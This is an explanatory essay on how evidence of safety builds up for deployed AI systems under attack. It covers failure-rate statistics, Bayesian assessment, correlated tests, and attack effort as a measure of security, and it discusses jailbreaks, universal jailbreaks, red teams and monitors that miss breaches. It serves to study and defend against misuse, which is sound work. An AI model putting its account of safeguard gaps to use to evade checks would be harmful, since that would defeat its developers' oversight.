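# How evidence of safety builds up for AI systems in use under attack

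## Why can a milestone be confirmed on a date when safety cannot?

An AI system in use is safe if it rarely does serious harm and rarely helps anyone else do it. Companies release these systems with incomplete evidence of safety, which consists of test results, experience with earlier versions, and arguments that the tests will carry over to real use. After release, more evidence comes from ordinary users and from people who try to get the system to do what it should refuse, so the strength of the evidence depends on when it is assessed. A product launch planned for a given month can be confirmed that month by checking whether the product is on sale.

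### What a company releases, and who tests it

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an answer. It is only part of what a company releases as a chatbot or coding assistant, though people often call the product itself "the model". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats the product as one "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and people. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged answers and the procedures for narrowing the system's use. A judgement of safety covers the whole macrosystem in a particular setting and for a limited period, which the paper calls the deployment window.

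Safeguards are any measures that keep an AI system from helping with harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a fairly full set of them. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen each request and answer. It bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and checks identities to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses in these safeguards, and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on the weaknesses found. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, adds filtering dangerous material out of the training data and running evaluations before release that inform the terms on which a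 developer releases the model.

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system intending to cause harm or break its rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Someone with an ordinary jailbreak may have to search for a new one to get the next forbidden question answered. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden questions. Clymer and colleagues define it as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the attacker gets the same response as they would with unrestricted access.

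The failure rate is the probability that one request, or one hour of use, ends in a given harm or breach. The choice of unit matters because an attacker can spread an operation over several requests that each look harmless, and a developer who counted only bad single requests would miss it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a monitoring service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for this problem. The service looks for patterns across requests, whereas older screening checked them one at a time.

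Several parties produce the evidence. The developer usually starts, with a red team: people or programs that it employs to attack the system, so that they find its weaknesses and report them. Outside testers may follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors who will work with OpenAI's internal models, source code and monitoring systems. Users add evidence through the sheer amount of what they ask. Attackers add some too, but only when they publish, sell or get caught; a person who has found a hole and keeps quiet leaves the developer's record clean. Governments can act on what others find, as when a US directive after a reported safeguard bypass led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

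Most of these parties become involved late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the public can misuse the model only during external deployment.

A safety case combines the evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The threshold for "safe enough" can be a number. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe during the deployment window. In traditional engineering, safety case writers list all the hazards before operation begins. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, since some capabilities and risks are discovered only in tests that resemble deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases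 as something to build towards, and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

### Two statements

Suppose a company says in January that its model will ship in March, and that fewer than one attack in a million will succeed over the next year. By 1 April, anybody can check whether the model shipped in March, and nothing that happens later will change the answer.

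Much larger targets can take the same form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of creating, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. OpenAI may miss the date, and people may disagree about whether the system counts as an automated researcher. But in April 2028 an examiner will be able to check whether there is a system and, if there is, give it research tasks and look at the results.

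In a narrow sense, the attack claim has a date too. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can refute a prediction that a system will be breached unless the prediction names an interval, because the breach may not have happened yet. If the claim covers a year, somebody could in principle check it on 31 December by dividing that year's successful attacks by all attacks that year.

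In practice nobody has either number, because attackers do not register their attempts and those who succeed have good reason to hide it. The company also needed the answer in January, when it decided to release. Customers and regulators mostly want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that the next attack succeeds. A year's tally is only a sample from that probability, so it can show that some rates are more likely than others but cannot determine the exact rate.

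### One failure against many successes

Writing about ordinary programs in *Structured programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show that a program has bugs but not that it has none, because there are far too many possible inputs for a sample to settle the question. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* cites an exception from Dijkstra himself, that a tester can try every input if the inputs are finite. This doesn't help with a language model, because a request of only ten words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^47 forms, most of them nonsense, and real requests can run to pages.

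This is especially true of systems under attack, because people keep thinking of new inputs to try. Pavlovic (2015), in *Towards a Science of Trust*, adapts a passage by the physicist Richard Feynman about scientific theories. Testers can prove a system insecure, but passing every test shows only that it has not been proved insecure yet, since later testers may bring attacks that nobody had considered. He concludes that every security claim has a lifetime, as cryptographers have long accepted for keys. Herley gives the example of a password of six lowercase letters that he had used at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not make the password secure, nor do they refute the experts who would call it insecure.

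Herley concludes that defenders can learn from a new attack that a system needs another safeguard, but can never learn from observation that it could do without one. So safeguards accumulate, and nobody has a systematic way to rank them.

Even a mathematical proof of security rests on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and a successful attack can overturn them. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that each counterexample helps to narrow the gap between the formal model and the real system. That seems right, but finding counterexamples takes time.

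A single successful attack disproves only the claim that no attack ever succeeds, which a careful developer won't make. It is strong evidence against the claim that fewer than one in a million attacks succeed, but it doesn't disprove it. If every attack had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of success, there would still be about a 1% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attacks. A record with no successes is far weaker evidence for the claim. Even if the true rate were ten times the claimed one, there would be about a 90% chance that all 10,000 attacks would fail.

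An example of Pavlovic's shows that whether an observer trusts a system can depend on the decision rule. Suppose that a trustworthy system runs normally 98% of the time, runs late 1% of the time, blocks 0.5% of the time and crashes 0.5% of the time. An observer sees one crash. If the rule is to reject any hypothesis that gave the observed event less than a 1% chance, the observer stops trusting the system. The statistician Ronald Fisher wanted a stricter rule, which adds up the chances of all events at least as unlikely as the one observed. Blocks and crashes together come to exactly 1%, which is not below the limit, so the observer keeps trusting the system. Under either rule, an observer who saw a single normal run would not reject the hypothesis that the system is trustworthy.

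Trouble-free use slowly lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is the highest rate still compatible with the observations at a stated confidence, usually 95%.

### Exposure, attack effort and calendar time

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Ruling out these explanations requires knowing how much the record covers, which depends on three quantities.

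Exposure is the amount of use a system has had, counted in requests, tasks or hours. It matters because some dangerous inputs are rare enough for tests to miss but common enough to turn up in deployment. Clymer and colleagues call these black swans. If one request in ten million sets off a dangerous answer, a test of 10,000 requests has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a request. A service that handles ten million requests a day will receive about one a day.

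Attack effort is the skilled time, money and computation that attackers have spent on a system. A million requests for recipes involve almost none of it. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an early attempt to measure it. A researcher from Chalmers University in Sweden presented an experiment in which students tried to breach a system, and the times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. On that distribution, holding out for an hour is very little evidence of security, because 78% of attempts would still be unsuccessful by then. The share falls to 14% after eight hours and about one in 400 after a full day.

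Clymer and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. For each member of the red team, the developer plots the harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. They consider a novice attacker with less than $30,000 who works on a harmful project for more than two weeks. A two-day test can represent that effort only if the testers are much better than the novice.

Some evidence arrives only as the months pass, however heavily the system is used. People invent new methods of attack, the pool of attackers grows, and safeguards that held at release may stop working. For this reason, the hypothetical developer in the 2025 paper keeps its red team working after release, following black markets and social media, and forecasts the risk only about a month ahead. Harm also takes time to surface. The detection share is the fraction of failures that anyone notices and records, and the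 reporting delay is the time between a failure and when those who must judge the system learn of it. If the delay is long, last month's record may be clean only because the reports have not yet arrived.

Exposure, attack effort and calendar time grow at very different speeds. Exposure can rise a thousandfold on the day of a public launch, though a developer can limit it through staged release, giving small groups access first and adding more users as evidence comes in. Attack effort depends on how interested attackers are, and a developer can add some before launch by hiring testers. A developer can't speed up calendar time. If a new version replaces the system forty days into a planned sixty, the old version's record ends at forty days.

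### Capability is uncertain too

Capability milestones are harder to confirm than launch dates because measurements of capability are also subject to error. METR, for example, publishes wide intervals around its estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary. An AI classifier judged whether the company's agents had succeeded at their tasks, and the published success rates leave out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Someone could accept all these figures and still dispute that the system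 qualifies as a research intern.

Judgements of dangerous capability also change as evidence builds up. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the model at the Critical level, the first time the company had given a model that rating.

Safety claims are much harder to confirm than capability claims, though the difference is one of degree. One reason is that safety failures can be far rarer than task successes. If agents succeed at about half of their tasks, 400 independent tasks are enough to estimate the success rate to within about five percentage points, a tenth of its value. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with the same relative precision takes nearly 400 million attacks. Attackers also look for whatever the safeguards fail to cover,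 whereas a set of research tasks does not get harder because an agent has solved some of them. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together spend more effort on jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Finally, a tester can check the result of a trial task when the task ends, but the developer may learn of a successful misuse months later or never.

Some claims about capability cannot be confirmed on a date either. One good demonstration shows that a system can do something, which is why evidence could establish that Astra meets the threshold. But according to the 2024 paper, a developer who rests a safety case on a system's inability to do something must argue that its red team is competitive with users at finding dangerous strategies, including other software that users might build around the model. The paper predicts that red teams will miss the best such software for any given task,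 so a finding of inability holds only until a user builds that software.

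## How much trouble-free use does a safety claim need?

Suppose for now that nobody attacks the system. Its users ask ordinary questions, and so far no request has led to the harm that the safety claim is about. The developer wants to know how low a failure rate this record supports.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate per request. Assume that it is the same for every request and that requests succeed or fail independently of one another. One request then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a long clean record would be. By the usual convention, an assessor rejects any p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore the p that solves

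(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With one failure instead of none, the 95% figure rises from 3 to about 4.7.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for software in safety-critical equipment. The multiples also hold for hours of continuous operation if failures occur at a constant rate. The table below applies them to requests. Its last two columns are for a hypothetical chatbot that answers a billion requests a day.

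| Failure rate claimed | Clean requests needed, 95% confidence | Clean requests needed, 99% confidence | Time for the chatbot to receive the 95% number | Failures a day if the rate is exactly as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 0.26 seconds | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2.6 seconds | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 26 seconds | 10,000 |
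| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.3 minutes | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 43 minutes | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 7.2 hours | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3 days | 1 |

A request counts as clean only if somebody has established that the answer did no harm. If every answer could be checked, a popular product could support almost any claim on these numbers by the end of its first week. Suppose instead that the company can properly check 10,000 randomly chosen answers a day. After 30 days without a failure, it has checked 300,000 answers and can put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate, which still allows 10,000 harmful answers every day. A claim of one in a million would take 300 days of checking, and one in a billion would take about 820 years. An automated checker could read every answer,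 but the claim would then be only as good as the evidence that the checker is reliable.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines 95% confidence to mean that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. Ladkin explains it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds, which is how most people read it, but the derivation above doesn't show that. To work out the probability that the claim is true, an assessor also needs a view of how likely the claim was before the test.

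### An even chance of as much again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took up this problem because some industries were asking for failure rates that no feasible test could confirm. The best-known requirement, from civil aviation, was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

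The two authors prefer to ask how likely the system is to survive a further period, given that it has survived so far. Call the unknown failure rate per hour λ. If λ is constant, the chance of running for t0 hours without a failure is e^(−λt0). An assessor with no opinion about λ might treat all values as equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a flat prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior by the chance of the observed record and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The assessor's belief about λ then has the density t0 × e^(−λt0). To predict the next t hours, the assessor averages the chance of surviving them, e^(−λt), over that belief:

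P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t0 e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of avoiding failure is 10% over the next 9,000 hours, and it reaches 95% only over about the next 53. An assessor needs a record of 19 years without failure to be 95% sure that the next year will also be free of failure.

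This is consistent with the rule of three, though it looks much harsher. Under the flat prior, the 95% upper bound on λ is again 3/t0, but many rates below that bound make trouble in the next t0 hours quite likely. The chance of getting through those hours without trouble is 37% if λ is 1/t0, and only 5% if λ is 3/t0. So three million clean requests support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million, but they also leave an even chance of at least one failure in the next three million. This is one argument for widening a release step by step, so that the next period of use is never much larger than the last.

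Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic. Another common way to express ignorance gives every order of magnitude of λ the same weight. It fails in just this case, because with no failures on the record the resulting probabilities do not add up to a finite total and predict nothing. They therefore also give a formula for assessors who do have an opinion. Two numbers describe the prior, a and b, which act roughly like a failures in b hours of earlier experience:

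P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

Whether an assessor can conclude from 1,000 clean hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. One prior that leads to this conclusion is a gamma distribution over the failure rate with a = 0.11 and b = 837. An assessor with this prior gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. The 1,000 clean hours raise that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

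The limit still applies when engineers fix each fault as it appears. Littlewood and Strigini analyse the test record of a command and control system whose engineers did this. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold, because testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

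Another way to reduce testing is to test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, and a filter misses one harmful answer in a thousand, the combination should fail once in a million requests, provided that the harmful answers the model actually gives are no harder to spot than those in the filter's own test. A few thousand tests of each part then seem enough to support the claim. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same assumption for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In experiments, running several versions together improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others too.

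Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say their 1993 paper never set a ceiling on the reliability anyone can claim for software, although people later cited it as setting one, often at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They also note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The weak points then become the test set-up and the program that judges the answers, which engineers call the test oracle. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can run a language model through millions of test questions cheaply but have to trust another program to mark the results.

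### What prior knowledge is worth

In the simplest case of Bayesian updating, an assessor starts with odds between two hypotheses, say 9 to 1 that a system is safe. The assessor estimates how probable the observed record is under each hypothesis and multiplies the odds by the ratio of those probabilities. If a safe system is twice as likely as an unsafe one to produce the record, the odds become 18 to 1.

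In practice, a failure rate can take infinitely many values, and a full prior must assign a weight to every range of them. Hardly anyone can defend an opinion that detailed. Zhao and colleagues object to the habit of choosing a mathematically convenient curve for the prior, because its shape adds assumptions that the assessor never meant to make. These assumptions soon stop mattering much when there are many failures, but when there are none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the curve.

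Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the part of a prior that they can justify, for instance that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many complete priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the test and reports that conclusion.

Their main example is self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. In a widely cited 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8 is about 275 million. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives the same distance to within a mile.

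Zhao and colleagues then suppose that, before the cars go on the road, an assessor is already 90% sure they are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify in the traditional way and which stops the car when the main system fails. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts the whole 90% on the cars being exactly 100 times safer than humans, the lowest level of safety the belief allows. It puts the other 10% on the cars being just barely worse than humans, because those are the unsafe cars most likely to produce a clean record.

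That leaves two hypotheses, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe one. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by only 19/9, or about 2.1. Over n clean miles the ratio between the two hypotheses is very nearly e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The distance needed is therefore

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10^−8) ≈ 69 million miles

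Someone who gives the cars only a 10% chance of being that safe starts from odds of 1 to 9. To reach 95% confidence, the test must multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock asked for. Someone who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles by the same formula, almost exactly their number.

So the strong prior replaces about 206 million miles of driving with an argument about engineering. Anyone who accepts 69 million miles as enough has accepted the 90% on other grounds, and a critic should examine those grounds first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate how hard it is to justify 90%. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, the expected chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. A developer of AI models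 would need eight earlier models for which somebody had established the same very low failure rate, and would face the same shortage of evidence for each one.

The conservative method also limits how strong a safety claim can be. No matter how far the cars drive without a fatality, an assessor who has stated only this prior can never support a claim that they are more than 100 times safer than humans, because the prior gives no basis for distinguishing a fatality rate at that level from a lower one.

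A single failure can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a safety claim. With the same strong prior, the formula above gives about 186 million miles without a fatal accident to support a claim of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues find that after one fatal accident, it takes 3.88 billion miles. The mileage rises this much because the worst-case prior changes with the evidence. They assume that no car can have a fatal accident less often than once in 10^15 miles, since even a perfect driving system can lose a tyre. Once an accident has happened, the worst case is that safe cars would have had accidents only at that minimum rate. An accident would then have been almost impossible for a safe car, so it counts as heavily as it can against the hypothesis that the car is safe.

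Being cautious therefore means something different for each question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for Littlewood and Strigini's question, the chance that the next m uses will all succeed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 uses without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. But a uniform prior commits the assessor to a weight for every range of failure rates. Salako and Muhammad keep only the weights it gives to failure rates below two cut-offs, one in a million and one in 10,000, and assume the worst about everything else. This raises the requirement to 46,861 uses. With a lower second cut-off, the requirement is about 39,000 or 40,000.

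The uniform prior, which many people would have considered neutral, thus lacked roughly nine-tenths of the caution the problem calls for. If the record contains one failure, the claim needs 9,229 uses in total under the uniform prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative method. If the second cut-off is above about two in 10,000, no number of later successes would restore the claim.

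### Trials that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent trials, but real requests often come in batches. If a billion requests consist of groups of 100 near-copies that succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as ten million independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 100 times higher than it appears.

It can be hard to decide what counts as one trial. Ladkin describes a client who wants to run a critical function on an existing operating system and has about 100 million hours of logs without a failure of that function. That would be more than enough to support a claim of one failure in ten million hours if the chance of failure at each moment never depended on what came before. But software that has entered a bad state may be microseconds from a certain crash. A whole run from start-up to shut-down might serve as a single trial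 instead, but each run has its own long sequence of inputs, which will probably never occur again, and Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future runs will resemble past ones.

Certain nuclear protection systems avoid the first difficulty because they return to the same initial state after every use, so one use cannot affect the next. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones is similar, with each conversation counting as one trial. The comparison no longer holds if the chatbot keeps information about its users between conversations.

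Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that if a conservative assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, a long enough series of successes can lower the assessor's confidence in the system. They add to the usual model the probability that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if this probability equals the overall failure rate, while a higher value means that successes and failures come in runs.

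Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Suppose the assessor gives a 24% probability to the system failing once in 10,000 uses, and 1% to the possibility that it fails more often than that but the tests are so alike that it will pass them all if it passes the first. (This split of the remaining 25% is invented for simplicity.) In the worst case, the system covered by the 75% fails exactly once in 100,000 uses.

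Confidence that the system is good rises from 75% to 87% after 10,000 clean tests and to 96% after 100,000, but falls to 0.3% after a million. Even a good system should fail about ten times in a million uses, so a perfect score is very unlikely if the system is good but certain if the tests are useless.

The suspicion can be about the testing alone. Salako and Zhao mention test inputs that happen to be easy, a generator that never produces difficult ones, and an oracle that misses errors. Even a very small suspicion can matter. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are certainly independent, the 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound is one in ten, about two thousand times higher.

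Confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults at all, because a million passed tests are as consistent with a faultless system as with a bad system and useless tests. An assessor who is 70% sure beforehand that the system is faultless, with the same 1% doubt about the tests, can approach about 98.6% confidence. Faultlessness is a reasonable hope for a simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao do not extend that hope to self-driving cars, because these depend on machine learning, and there is no better reason to extend it to a chatbot.

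The collapse depends on taking the worst case literally. After a million clean tests, most assessors would partly suspect that the system is better than they had thought. But if they have no independent reason to think so, the collapse is a fair warning that at some point more tests of the same kind stop helping. A few early failures can make it easier to reach high confidence later, because they show that the tests can produce a failure. For the same reason, a developer may learn more from planting known bad answers and seeing whether the checker catches them than from running another million questions.

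Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, repeat the check with a more detailed model that distinguishes two kinds of failure. Conservative confidence again rises and then falls towards zero as failure-free results accumulate, unless the assessor is certain that the results are independent. The simple calculation remains a good guide for longer when the assessor has less doubt about independence.

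### Records with something missing

That 2026 paper is mainly about poor record-keeping. Its example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows each manoeuvre the car plans or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and some logs record that it failed but not how.

Until the first failure, assessors with detailed logs need the same number of correct decisions as assessors with coarse logs. After a failure, the numbers they calculate can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. One who knows only that there was a mistake calculates a number about a thousand times smaller, even though both use the conservative method. These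 figures depend on a very demanding target chosen for illustration. Their size matters less than the direction of the error, which is that the assessor with the coarse log underestimates how much evidence is needed to trust the system.

The gap becomes infinite if the assessor cannot rule out that one of the two mistakes is one a good monitor would never make. In the worst case, that is the mistake on record, so confidence drops to zero and no later success restores it. An assessor with the coarse log would see confidence recover. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who lacks the details consider every combination of mistakes that could add up to the total, and report the lowest confidence among them.

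Some failures may also be missing from the log. Ladkin's conditions for using the standard formulas include perfect detection, and few records of AI use come close to it. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, zero noticed failures in n requests give an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the failure rate, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. When people notice one failure in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times higher.

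### Use unlike the test

The formulas also require future requests to come from the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin insists that the two distributions must be exactly the same. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records of normal operation usually won't include this. If a customer's inputs match those records except that this combination occasionally occurs, the software will occasionally fail despite its excellent history.

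The people who built a system may not know what it depends on. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning signals, because the developer had deliberately avoided them. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of trouble-free use would not have revealed this dependence as long as the signal was always available.

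The requests people send a chatbot change with the news, the school year and each new group of users, so a trouble-free record from spring covers only part of what people will ask in autumn. These changes are unrelated to the system's weaknesses, but an attacker deliberately looks for requests that the record lacks.

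## What changes when some users are attackers?

An ordinary user who triggers a harmful answer does so by accident. If one request in ten million triggers one, that user's next request is no more likely to do so than any other ordinary user's. An attacker who finds such a request can send it again, share it, or save it for when it will do more damage. A million requests from ordinary users without a harmful answer are therefore very weak evidence about the next request from someone trying to get one.

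### Chosen inputs

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked how much of reliability theory carries over to security. Reliability engineers think of a fault as a set of inputs that make the system fail. In ordinary use, inputs arrive with roughly fixed probabilities, so engineers can estimate how often the system will fail. Under attack, those probabilities change, because attackers abandon lines of attack that seem exhausted and invent new ones that nobody had thought of when the system went into use. Some attacks, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, involve no input to the software.

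Littlewood and colleagues do not think this rules out the use of probability. Nature also produces inputs that engineers could have foreseen but didn't, and to a system's owner these look the same as attacks, since the owner planned for neither. But the calculations need care, as one of their examples shows. Suppose there are 10,000 possible passwords, and an attacker tries them one at a time without repeating any. The first guess has a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. After 9,000 failures only 1,000 passwords are left, so the next guess has a one-in-1,000 chance, and the attacker is certain to get in within 1,000 more. An owner who treated the 9,000 failures as independent trials would apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance per attempt is below one in 3,000, and that limit would keep falling with each further failure while the real chance rose.

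The attacker could also sell the list of failed guesses to someone else, who would then need much less effort to get in. Successes spread even more easily. Some weaknesses, such as a universal jailbreak, allow many breaches to follow the first with little extra work, so breaches come in clusters. Attacks may almost never succeed before anyone finds the jailbreak, but once it is public they may almost always succeed for anyone who has a copy, even though the system hasn't changed.

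Owners and attackers are also uncertain about different things. Even an owner who knew every weakness in the system would not know which attacks were coming. An attacker knows which attacks they will try but not which will work, and the owner may never detect some of the successful ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore imagine an observer who sees every breach, and suggest comparing the owner's impression with that observer's during a test. In practice, an owner could hire attackers and ask them afterwards which attacks had succeeded. If they had broken in ten times and the owner's monitoring had recorded four, it would be prudent to assume that the monitoring also misses some breaches by real attackers.

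### Attack effort in place of operating time

A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a deliberate breach, so hours of operation are a poor measure of security. Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring attack effort instead, with allowance for the attackers' experience and ability. This effort includes the hours an attacker spends studying the system offline or practising on a different one, which the owner never sees. Effort can also be instantaneous, as with a bribe, whose chance of working depends on its size.

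Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. The security of the system is then a function

R(x) = P(E > x)

which gives the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort x. In the simplest case the chance of success per hour of attack is a constant λ, so that R(x) = e^(−λx), and the formulas for trouble-free operation apply with hours of attack in place of hours of use. If skilled attackers have spent 3,000 hours without a break, the 95% upper bound on λ is one break per 1,000 hours. With a flat prior, there is an even chance of a break in the next 3,000.

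An owner usually wants to know something like the chance of getting through the next year without a breach, which also depends on how much effort attackers spend that year. Suppose a break takes 1,000 hours of attack on average. If attackers together spend 100 hours a month, the chance of a year without a break is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. If the system becomes popular and they spend 1,000 hours a month, the chance falls to e^(−12), about six in a million, even though the system is just as strong. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues prefer to express security as resistance to a stated effort, and to treat how much effort attackers will spend as a separate question.

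A result such as "no break in 3,000 hours of skilled effort" puts an upper limit on the hourly success rate of attackers who have the same kind of skill, tools and knowledge as the testers and keep working in the same way. It is much better evidence than 3,000 hours of ordinary use. Its weak point is the assumption that the hourly success rate stays constant.

An attacker will usually try the most promising ideas first. If those fail, the chance of success per hour falls because the remaining ideas are worse. A clean record is then stronger evidence of safety than the formula implies, at least against the same attacker. Learning has the opposite effect. Someone who has failed for 200 hours knows the system better than a newcomer, and may be more likely to break it in the 201st hour than in the first. Littlewood and colleagues think the two effects might roughly cancel, which would make the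 constant rate a fair approximation, but they leave the question open. They find the approximation more plausible for a system owner who faces many attackers in succession, each of whom makes a small effort and leaves.

Assuming a constant rate also means that only the attackers' total effort matters, so a thousand people who try for an hour each count the same as one team that tries for a thousand hours. But if a successful attack takes forty hours of preparation, the thousand people will never find it. If it takes one unusual idea, they may do better than the team, provided they don't all think of the same things. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether cooperating attackers could do better still by dividing the possible approaches among themselves. Theory about backup programs suggests they might, since programs that engineers deliberately make different can in principle fail together less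 often than independent ones would. A developer who reports attack effort should therefore state how many people took part and how long each worked, as well as the total.

How much effort attackers spend also depends on what they expect to gain from a breach, whether money, revenge or satisfied curiosity, and on what they would lose if caught. If a tester stops after 200 paid hours, the developer learns nothing about whether a criminal group expecting a large sum would stop there. The owner's loss from a breach is not a measure of the attacker's gain.

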